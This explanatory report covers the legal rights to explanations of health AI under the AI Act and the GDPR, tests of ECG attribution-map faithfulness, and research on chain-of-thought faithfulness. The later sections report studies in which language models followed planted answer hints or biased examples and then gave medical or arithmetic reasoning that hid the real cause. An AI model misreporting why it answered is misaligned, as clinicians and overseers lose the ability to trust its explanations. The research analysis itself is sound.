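Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

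The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it may not help the 62-year-old. Medical devices are high-risk because of Annex I, and most of them fall outside Article 86. Some also fall under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. If an emergency department used a device to rank patients by their vital signs, a patient at the bottom of the list could have a right to an explanation.

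Even then, the hospital would have to explain its decision, not necessarily the model's computation. It might tell the patient that the system put them in a low-priority group and that a nurse confirmed this after an examination. This explanation, much like those Vredenburgh recommends, would help a patient who wants to object, but it wouldn't show whether the model had relied on a shortcut. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably has little effect before then.

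### Explanations under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, may give patients a stronger claim. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions about them, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". This second right mainly covers decisions that involve no real human judgment and have legal or similarly significant effects.

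The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must include in case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

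The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about why people usually fail credit checks wouldn't be enough. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles Babic and colleagues' proposal to let people change the inputs and see how the result changes. With a language model, the company would have to repeat the test several times because the answers vary.

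If a hospital's software automatically ranked patients for a cardiologist by their watch flags, the 62-year-old could ask how their data led to their place in the queue and whether, for example, a week with fewer recording gaps would have changed it. The hospital might reply that its staff make the decision, but in an earlier case the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A hospital that nearly always follows the software's ranking could face the same argument.

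If a doctor really examines each case, the patient probably loses this right to an explanation of the model's logic. The patient then has to rely on the doctor, who may not know the logic either. Good human oversight makes a bad decision less likely, but it can also weaken the patient's legal claim to an explanation of the model.

### What each rule demands

The table sorts the rules by what they require as of December 2026. "Partly" means that a rule requires something less than an explanation of why the model produced the output.

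| Rule | Information about the system | Reasons for one output | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Yes | Partly: key variables, and how the logic applied to the patient | A summary for clinicians |
| US wellness policy | Little | No | The company's own validation |
| US device rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint transparency principles (voluntary) | Yes | When available | Yes |
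| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 (for devices from August 2028) | Yes | Partly: help with interpreting the output | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 (few medical devices) | The system's role in the decision | Partly: the decision's main elements | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 (automated decisions) | Yes | Yes | No |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation of an individual output, but it doesn't require the company to show that its outputs are usually right. A clinic could fully explain why its software ranked a patient last even if the ranking was bad. Under the device rules, a detector can pass its tests and still be wrong about a particular patient, and nobody has to disclose why.

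### The 62-year-old's message under these rules

To sell the message as a wellness feature, the company would have to leave out atrial fibrillation, because it would be hard to claim that naming a possible disease is unrelated to diagnosis. It might write, "You slept less than usual last week, and regular sleep is good for you." In the United States, the company could probably send this without FDA review. In the EU, neither the device rules nor the high-risk requirements for devices would apply. The company would have to make clear that the wearer is talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and the wearer could request a copy of their data, but nobody would have to explain why the model brought up sleep.

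The shorter message is safer in one respect, because it can't frighten anyone with a wrong diagnosis. But it leaves out the claim of atrial fibrillation, which an ECG could have tested. A wearer with the disorder might read the advice about sleep and never see a doctor.

If the company keeps the diagnosis, the message has to meet the rules for medical devices. Sending it to the doctor instead of the wearer wouldn't change that in the United States, because the software would still analyse a series of pulse intervals. The company would have to provide evidence of how well the detector works, and the doctor should be able to find its accuracy and limits in the instructions. The doctor would not be entitled under FDA or EU device rules to know why the detector raised the flag on Saturday.

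The exemption could apply at a later stage, for example after an ECG confirms atrial fibrillation and a cardiologist records the diagnosis. Software that reads this record and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments could be exempt, and the company would then have to show the basis for the list. So American law would require more explanation of the treatment options than of the flag that led to the diagnosis.

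The FDA recognises that one product can contain both device and non-device software, so a watch could include an authorised irregular-pulse detector and an unreviewed sleep coach. A language model with access to both might send the wearer a single message. If the model writes that poor sleep probably triggered the irregular pulse, it makes a medical claim that goes beyond what the detector was tested for and beyond the claims allowed for a wellness feature. The company would need separate evidence for that claim.

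## Whether attribution maps show what a signal model relied on

The FDA expects some companies to name the "key variables" behind a recommendation. That is easy enough when the input is a table of facts about a patient, but an ECG consists of thousands of voltages. The usual solution is an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by its share in the prediction and often shows the scores as colours on the trace. If the 62-year-old's doctor saw a map with Saturday afternoon in red, they would probably conclude that the detector had relied on data from that afternoon. Whether they would be right depends on how the software calculated the scores.

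Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, reviewed 25 studies and found that SHAP was a prominent method but that few researchers had evaluated explanations with users. Most of the evidence on whether attribution maps are faithful comes from signal classifiers, which turn a recording into a score for a diagnosis. Only some of that evidence applies to language models.

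### Four ways to calculate the scores

Let x be a recording, xᵢ its value at moment i, and f(x) the model's score for a diagnosis. Some methods also compare x with a baseline recording b, such as a flat line.

| Method | Score for moment i | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | How fast would the model's score change if the signal rose slightly at this moment? |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ | How much would this moment add to the score if the model responded equally strongly all the way from zero? |
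| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at b + t(x − b) | How much does this moment add as the baseline gradually turns into the recording? |
| SHAP | Sum over all groups S without i of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)] | How much does this moment add, on average, when it joins the others in a random order? |

In the formula for SHAP, n is the number of inputs, s is the size of the group S, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only the inputs in S. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the model's score for the recording and its score for the baseline. Many different sets of numbers have the same sum, so a map can look like a full account of the prediction without being one.

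Most networks can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP software has to fill in values for the inputs it leaves out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several ways to do this, which can give different results. Suppose a detector uses heart rate and ignores step count, although both rise when the wearer walks. If the software fills in values from other recordings, step count gets a score of zero. If it instead estimates the missing heart rate from the steps, step count gets a nonzero score even though it never influenced the prediction. The first method is more faithful to the detector, but it can create impossible combinations, such as a sleeper's heart rate with a runner's steps, and nobody knows whether the detector responds sensibly to those.

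Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs in the same order.

### Why tall peaks get high scores

The tallest spike in a heartbeat on an ECG is usually the R-peak, which appears when the main pumping chambers activate. The ST segment comes next and is normally almost flat. If it is raised or lowered, the heart muscle may be getting too little blood, a condition called ischaemia. A shift of a tenth of a millivolt can therefore matter more to a cardiologist than a peak 15 times as tall.

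Consider a model with only two inputs, both in millivolts:

score = 5 × ST segment + 0.5 × R-peak

This model is ten times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the R-peak. Suppose a patient's ST segment is at 0.1 mV and the R-peak at 1.5 mV.

| Method | ST segment | R-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, compared with a flat line | 0.5 | 0.75 |
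| Integrated gradients or SHAP, compared with a normal beat (0 mV and 1.4 mV) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × sign of the input | 5 | 0.5 |

Gradient × input scores the R-peak higher because the peak is so tall, and the peak does supply 0.75 of the total of 1.25. But a doctor wants to know why this ECG looks different from a healthy one, which also has a tall R-peak. Using a normal beat as the baseline addresses that question and gives the ST segment ten times the score of the peak, so the choice of baseline alone can reverse the order.

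The last row shows a different remedy, called SIGN, which replaces the input with +1 or −1 before multiplying. The height of the signal then no longer affects the score, and the ST segment scores highest. However, the ST segment would also score 5 if it were at an ordinary 0.001 mV. For this model, SIGN shows what the output is sensitive to, but not whether the patient's ST segment was abnormal enough to affect the result.

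### Thirteen methods tested on ECGs

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) examined whether real networks have this problem. They trained four networks on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, to recognise one condition each. Under clinical guidelines, doctors look at a mostly flat part of the heartbeat for ischaemia and for a slow connection between the upper and lower chambers. For blocks in the right or left branch of the heart's wiring, they look at the QRS complex, the group of tall waves around the R-peak. Two cardiologists helped define these regions. The researchers then applied 13 attribution methods to cases the networks had recognised correctly, and calculated how much of the positive score fell in the region defined for that condition.

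The table gives some of the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP.

| Method | Average correlation with signal height | Share on the ST segment in ischaemia | Share on the QRS complex in right branch block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.00 | 38.1% | 31.9% |
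| Gradient | 0.07 | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 47.7% | 90.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 29.0% | 96.2% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 14.7% | 91.1% |
| LRP | 0.67 | 4.6% | 97.0% |
| LRP with SIGN | 0.16 | 63.8% | 87.0% |

Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores on at least one condition, eight of them on ischaemia. LRP had the best result for right branch block and the worst for ischaemia, so testing it only on branch blocks would have given a very misleading impression.

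The two-input example suggests that the plain gradient should find the ST segment easily, but the gradient did slightly worse than chance, while gradient × input did better than chance on all four conditions. Gumpfer and colleagues suspect that subtracting a baseline does more harm than multiplying by the input. They also disclose that they invented SIGN, and the three methods that use it had the best worst-case results.

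The study's main limitation, which Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network recognised ischaemia from an unorthodox cue outside the ST segment, a perfectly faithful map would score badly. A program that coloured the ST segment red on every ECG would score 100% without using the network at all.

They argue that comparing the methods is still informative because all of them explained the same network, so LRP's 4.6% and the 63.8% with SIGN can't be equally good accounts of it. That is reasonable if both are meant to answer the same question. But the two-input example shows that one map can describe what a model is sensitive to while another describes what contributed to the score. Either way, a doctor who sees no colour on the ST segment can't tell whether the network ignored the segment or the method failed to show its influence.

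*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on heart ultrasound images. Researchers often check how much of a map falls inside an expert's outline of the heart's main chamber, but this score doesn't distinguish between models that rely on different things. The same caution applies to *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), which projects ECG attribution scores onto a path through the heart and finds that they then agree better with experts. The projected maps may be easier for a cardiologist to check, but better agreement with experts doesn't make them more faithful to the model.

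### Rhythms and frequencies

None of Gumpfer and colleagues' four conditions was a rhythm disorder, and rhythm is harder to show on a map. A map over time can colour each beat, but an irregular rhythm depends on the timing between beats. If every pulse on Saturday afternoon were red, the doctor still wouldn't know whether the detector had responded to the gaps, the height of the pulses or the average heart rate.

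Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, demonstrate the problem with a small network they built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It separates slow waves, at about one cycle per second, from fast ones, at about four. Integrated gradients over time highlighted points at regular intervals in both kinds of wave, which does little to explain why the network told them apart. When Kechris and colleagues calculated the scores over frequencies instead, all of the score went to one cycle per second for the slow wave and to four for the fast one.

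Their method works in three steps:

1. It converts the recording x into a list of frequencies, z, using the Fourier transform.
2. It treats the network as a function of z, by converting z back into a recording before the network receives it.
3. It applies integrated gradients to z, in a version adapted to the complex numbers that the Fourier transform produces.

The network and its output stay the same, and the scores are still complete. Other reversible conversions also work, so a researcher can choose one that suits the signal.

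Kechris and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist PPG. A clean pulse wave from a heart beating 72 times a minute consists mainly of a component at 1.2 cycles per second and a weaker one at 2.4. In one recording, the network was off by less than one beat per minute, and the map highlighted those two components. In another, it was off by almost 27 beats, and the map highlighted frequencies that didn't come from the heart. A map like this would be useful to the 62-year-old's doctor because it could show that the detector had responded to the rhythm of digging.

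To check the maps, they removed the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores, which changed the network's estimate by 66 beats per minute on average. Removing the top 3% of moments changed it by only 10. This comparison somewhat favours frequencies, because each one runs through the whole recording and removing it can alter every moment. When they instead kept only the top 3%, the estimate differed from the original by 38 beats per minute with frequencies and 95 with moments. The frequency map did better, but its top 3% was still far from enough to reproduce the network's original estimate.

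For seizure detection, attributing a model's output to sources is more helpful than attributing it to frequencies. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise, and a standard statistical method can partly separate them. When Kechris and colleagues kept only the source with the highest attribution score, the network's seizure probability changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept a random source. In one example, the top source contained most of the seizure activity, and the sources with muscle activity received no credit.

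*Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) used attribution maps that cover both time and frequency to examine a model of children's lung sounds. For normal sounds, one method attributed most of the effect to frequencies above the cut-off of a filter the researchers had already applied, where only a faint remainder of the sound was left. The model could be using a shortcut, which a map over time alone would not have revealed.

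Someone still has to choose what the map covers, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a map that looks clean but misleads people. Frequencies suit a steady heart rate, but the irregular beats of atrial fibrillation spread across many frequencies. For the 62-year-old's flag, a score for a named quantity, such as variation in the gaps between beats, would probably be more useful than either kind of map.

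### Scoring named parts of the heartbeat

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to SHAP to score the parts of an ECG that cardiologists already name, such as the QRS complex and the T wave. To measure what the QRS complex contributes, the method has to run the network on a heartbeat without that patient's QRS complex. A flat line in its place would not resemble a real heartbeat, so the software generates many plausible replacements, normally based on healthy people, and averages over them.

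The method can also score facts about the patient on the same scale. Menadjiev and colleagues used it on a network that looks for a thickened main pumping chamber, which doctors recognise chiefly from the height of the QRS complex. Over 40 cases, age had an average score of 1.66, the QRS complex 1.43 and sex 0.24. Age ranked first in 62.5% of cases. A map of the trace alone would have left out the most influential input, and a doctor might have thought the network had found something in the ECG when it had mostly responded to the patient's age. Relying on age isn't necessarily a fault, because some criteria for this condition depend on it, but the doctor already knew the patient's age.

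To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed each part and checked whether the parts with higher scores had more effect on the network. On ordinary ECG beats, where 1 is perfect, GRAIL scored 0.83 and the best competing method 0.66. But this test removed parts in the same way as GRAIL does. With a simpler replacement, GRAIL scored 0.37 and the best competitor 0.52, which suggests that part of GRAIL's lead in the first test came from sharing its removal method. The researchers haven't yet studied whether doctors find the scores useful.

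### What randomisation tests can establish

A randomisation test replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers, usually one layer at a time, and recalculates the map after each step. A faithful map should change, because the network has lost what it learned. If the map stays nearly the same, it mostly reflects the shape of the recording.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran this test on a network that detects atrial fibrillation from ECGs. For most of the 12 methods, the new maps soon had almost no correlation with the originals. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (a smoothed version of plain gradients) and guided backpropagation. Their maps still somewhat resembled the originals when every layer was random.

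Passing the test doesn't show that a map is right. A map with all its scores in reverse order would change just as much, so it would pass too. Integrated gradients passed, although Gumpfer and colleagues found that it followed the height of the signal more closely than any other method, possibly because they ignored whether scores were positive or negative. Random parameters can flip the signs and so destroy the correlation between two maps, even if both still give their largest scores, ignoring sign, to the tallest peaks.

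Failing the randomisation test isn't conclusive either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites research showing that maps can remain deceptively similar because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. A failed test is a good reason to distrust a method, but it doesn't show how much of a particular map is wrong.

Arends and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, using the same data but different random starting points. All the networks were accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. The methods may be unreliable, or the networks may have learned to rely on different things, in which case faithful maps should differ. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method at 0.82, but it was also one of the three whose maps still somewhat resembled the originals after full randomisation, so some of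 its consistency may come from the ECGs rather than the networks.

### What deletion tests can establish

A deletion test removes the parts of the input with the highest attribution scores and measures how quickly the model's output score falls. This is closer to what the doctor wants to know, because it changes the input and observes how the model's output changes. Rerunning the detector without Saturday afternoon's data is a simple version of this test.

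The result means little without a comparison. In the lung-sound study, the researchers removed pieces of each recording either in the map's order or at random, and averaged the model's score over the course of the removals. A lower average means the score fell faster. On one task the average was 0.605 with the map and 0.719 at random, and on the other it was 0.507 and 0.688. The maps therefore identified parts that affected the model's score, although the advantage over random order was modest on the first task.

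A deletion test has to replace the deleted part with something, so it has the same problem as the baseline. In the two-input example, replacing the R-peak with a flat line lowers the score by 0.75 and replacing the ST segment lowers it by 0.5, which would seem to confirm that the peak matters more. Using a normal beat as the replacement lowers the score by 0.05 for the peak and 0.5 for the ST segment, which would seem to confirm that the ST segment matters more.

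Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a similar effect in breast scans. They first tested six attribution methods by painting parts of a scan black. Lower scores are better, and the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, barely different from the 0.355 for random order. When they instead made the network skip those parts in its calculations, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.447 and random order scored 0.512. The first test probably showed so little difference because black patches disrupt the network's output wherever they are.

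A comparison of coloured and ordinary ECG images shows another way a deletion test can mislead. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two identical networks to recognise heartbeats with a dangerously slow electrical recovery. One received ordinary black traces, and the other received the same traces with the area under the recovery phase coloured according to the phase's length and the heart rate. When tested on people with epilepsy who were new to both networks, the colour network found 68.0% of the risky beats and the black-trace network found 18.4%, with similar rates of false alarms.

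The colour network's explanations also seemed far more faithful. With one method, their median faithfulness score was 0.82, compared with −0.63 for the other network. But the test measured how far the predicted risk fell when the researchers altered the highlighted parts, and if a network has missed a risky beat, its predicted risk is already low and can't fall much further. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network's explanations were no longer more faithful, and with three methods they were less faithful. Hutchinson and colleagues point this out themselves.

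The colour network's maps were still more stable on those 20 beats, and more of their score fell on the recovery phase. The second result is less surprising, because the researchers had put the colour there. The colours also came from the same risk chart as the correct answers, so the network had help that an ordinary ECG doesn't provide.

Together, these tests can expose a bad map and show that a highlighted part of the signal affected the model, but they can't show which property of that part mattered. For example, a highlighted hour on Saturday afternoon would pass the same test whether it contained real atrial fibrillation or only digging.

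### From classifiers to language models

A classifier gives each diagnosis one score, which an attribution map can explain. A language model writes a sentence word by word, so to make a map for "Atrial fibrillation is possible", a developer first has to choose a number to explain. One option is how much more likely the model is to write that sentence than "The rhythm looks normal". Fixing both sentences in advance also keeps the comparison the same if the model's output varies between runs.

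If an encoder turns the pulse wave into numbers for the language model, the developer can calculate gradients through both networks, back to the wave. This requires access to the parameters, so only the company that runs a closed model can do it. Outsiders could still remove part of the recording and ask again several times to see whether the answer changes.

In many current products, an attribution map can't show which parts of the pulse wave the language model relied on, because the model receives only a flag and some daily figures. A map of the detector could help explain the flag, and a separate map of the language model could score the words and figures in its prompt. If a company showed the wearer the detector's map beside the language model's sentence, the map would not explain how the language model produced that sentence.

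The effect of signal height should appear wherever software multiplies a gradient by the input, because it comes from the formula, not the kind of network. Gumpfer and colleagues' percentages come from one network design and four heart conditions, so they do not generalize. The result about age is still a useful warning, because a language model's prompt may also include the wearer's age, and a map of the pulse wave alone would not show the effect of age.

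Deletion tests are easier to transfer because they also work on written explanations. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) describes a system that classifies heartbeats and writes down the evidence for its answer. For 160 beats, the researchers disrupted the feature that each explanation cited, such as the width of the QRS complex or the regularity of the gaps between beats. They concluded from the effect on accuracy that the explanations were at least partly faithful. For a stronger conclusion, such a test should also disrupt features that the explanation didn't mention, because damage to any important part of a heartbeat can make it harder to classify.

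## Whether a language model's stated reasoning shows why it answered

An attribution map is a clumsy way to explain a whole sentence, but a language model can write its own explanation. A model's stated reasoning is its written account of how it reached an answer, called a chain of thought if the model writes the steps before the answer. If the 62-year-old's doctor asks why the model gave poor sleep as the cause, it might reply that the pulse was irregular on Saturday afternoon, that the wearer slept under six hours a night that week, and that short sleep can bring on atrial fibrillation. That reply could be grounded and plausible without being faithful.

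### How the text and the computation can come apart

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and for each one its network processes all the text so far, including the question and the model's own words. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer that follows it, much as written notes help a person do long division. But the network can also get from the question to the answer without using the chain of thought.

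*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models often take both routes at once. It also reports that writing out steps improves answers mainly in mathematics and formal logic, and often makes little difference on questions that test knowledge. Many medical questions test knowledge, so the steps may contribute little to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's stated reasoning with its internal activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One internal route worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others did more ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, probably because that is how people explain addition.

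A chain of thought can also contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct 13 cm to work out the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different result, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down.

### Early tests with hints and deleted steps

Researchers usually test stated reasoning by changing something and checking whether the explanation reflects the change. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in their explanations, which instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

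Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed a model's stated reasoning without changing the question. If the model's answer stays the same after someone deletes a step or replaces the whole chain with dots, the answer probably didn't depend on that text. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

Companies have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. Training for longer reasoning seems to make models mention hints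 more often, although DeepSeek-R1's differing results of 39% and 59% suggest that the rate depends heavily on the test.

### Three commercial models and 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. The questions describe patients in writing and include no sensor recordings.

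In the first experiment, each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and support each one with an exact quote from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quote at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

The researchers' printed example shows a weakness of their method. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells with large pockets full of microbes. The model's first step cites the "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers blank out that phrase, the next sentence of the case still mentions hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". The model can still read about the infections there, so an unchanged answer would not show that the finding was irrelevant.

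Afolabi and colleagues also compared how often a removal made a correct answer wrong with how often it made a wrong answer correct. Corrections were more common, at 14% to 31% against 5% to 11%, which they interpret as a sign that many cited steps did not cause the answers. This evidence is weak because the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, and for Claude and Gemini the difference could easily be chance.

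The second experiment repeated Turpin's idea with three example questions whose right answer was always B. It had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Newer models may be better at ignoring such patterns, or three examples may be too few to establish a pattern.

In the third experiment, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. A correct hint raised accuracy to 99% or 100%. The table shows the results for incorrect hints.

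| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler mentions. Even so, the results strongly suggest a serious omission. The hint turned most correct answers into wrong ones, and two of the three models gave medical arguments for the wrong answers without referring to it. Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other two, but it chose the hinted answer 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

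Leaving the hint out of the stated reasoning is a more serious fault than following it. Developers train these models to do what the prompt asks, and a line that states the correct answer is close to an instruction. A junior doctor might also defer to a consultant's note, but other doctors would want to know that the note was the reason.

### Six models and a score for cited concepts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) also removed the evidence, and tried to measure faithfulness with a single number. They used 150 MedQA questions, so this test, too, used text and no sensor data. The six models were mostly small or openly available, and included GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training.

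Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If A(q) is the answer to question q, the score is

(number of cited concepts c for which A(q without c) ≠ A(q)) ÷ (number of cited concepts)

In a worked example from Bolla and colleagues, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the mother took lithium during pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or underactive parathyroid glands changed the answer. Removing the unusual facial features or the mother's substance use did not, and the researchers call these two concepts "post-hoc rationalisations". Three of the five concepts changed the answer, so the score is 0.60.

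Across all models and questions, they report that 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The figure was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. They call this the "correctness paradox" and suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts, then justify them with plausible medical language. The figure was also lower for questions on which a model gave the same answer every time, so they warn against treating consistency as a sign of sound reasoning.

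### When any two of three findings are enough

Suppose a model checks a patient for three findings and diagnoses a disease whenever at least two are present. Its explanation lists every finding that is present. That explanation is faithful, but its faithfulness score depends on the patient.

| Findings present | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after removing any one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | Yes | 0/3 = 0 |
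| Only two | Yes | No | 2/2 = 1 |

When all three findings are present, removing any one leaves two, so the answer never changes. The model therefore scores zero even though it used every finding it cited. A model that ignored the findings and based its answer on the patient's age would also score zero, so a score of zero is consistent with either a faithful explanation or an invented one.

SHAP handles this case better because it adds the findings in every possible order. A finding changes the outcome only when it is added second, which happens in a third of the orders, so each finding gets a score of 1/3.

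Exam questions and real patients often present several clues to the same disease. The boy's silver hair and unusual blood cells might be enough for the diagnosis without any mention of infections. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort their score, and Afolabi and colleagues call their removals a lower bound on causal influence. Both papers still conclude that the explanations are often unfaithful, but the removal experiments support only the narrower claim that few cited findings were necessary on their own.

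The correctness paradox may have the same source. When many clues agree, a model will usually be right, and removing one clue won't change its answer. It will be wrong more often when the evidence is finely balanced, and one missing clue can then change the answer. A perfectly faithful model could therefore score lower on its correct answers than on its wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a cited symptom changed the answer less often than removing cited anatomy, 19.2% against 31.8%. They advise doctors to be wary of explanations based on symptoms, but removing one symptom would naturally have little effect if the case lists several symptoms of the same disease.

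Random variation shifts the score in the opposite direction. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times with nothing removed, using a setting that makes answers vary. They don't report using those runs as a baseline for the removals, but their figures allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Runs that departed from the usual answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
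| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

If the removal test used the same setting, noise could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but less than half of MedGemma's. Noise would also produce higher scores on the questions a model answers inconsistently. It may have affected the newborn example too. The printed summary of the case never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's own conclusion, so it is unclear what the researchers removed or why the answer changed.

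A better test would remove concepts in combination and also repeat each question with nothing removed. Five concepts have 31 combinations, so the full study would need 27,900 runs plus the repeats, instead of 4,500. That is feasible for short exam questions. If the answer stayed the same about as often under every combination as it did when the question was merely repeated, the case that the stated reasoning is a rationalisation would be much stronger.

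Different models also cited different reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts on their combined lists appeared on both. For comparison, two lists of five with one concept in common would score 11%. Some of the difference may be wording, but agreement on an answer is still poor evidence that two models share a reason. Their different reasons don't show that either explanation is false, since two doctors can make the same diagnosis from different clues.

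The hint experiment avoids the redundancy problem. Adding the hint changed the answers, so other clues would not have produced the same answers without it, and redundancy can't justify leaving it out of the stated reasoning. Of the two studies' results, this is the best evidence that stated reasoning can omit a cause of the answer.

### From exam questions to watch data

Medical research on this problem is only beginning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) calls faithfulness the weakest dimension of current evaluations. Its non-exhaustive review found one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and that study used multiple-choice questions. The closest test on sensor data so far is in *DeepArrhythmia*, which disrupted the heartbeat features that explanations cited.

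Redundancy is probably a bigger problem with watch data than with an exam. A developer could delete "minutes asleep" from the 62-year-old's record, but a bad night may also show up in overnight movement, resting heart rate and heart rate variability. If the model still blamed poor sleep, it might have inferred the short nights from those figures, or it might write the same sentence to everyone with an irregular pulse. The developer could replace all the sleep-related data with data from good nights and run the model 20 times on each version, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

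The result with hints applies more directly, because the detector's flag is a kind of hint. The language model receives the flag, which marks the pulse as irregular, before it interprets the record. The model could repeat that finding and support it with facts about heart rate and age, and the doctor would think that two systems had reached the same conclusion independently. To test for this, a developer could add false flags to ordinary records and measure how often the model's answer agrees with them and how often its explanation cites the flag as a reason.

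### Whether an incomplete explanation is unfaithful

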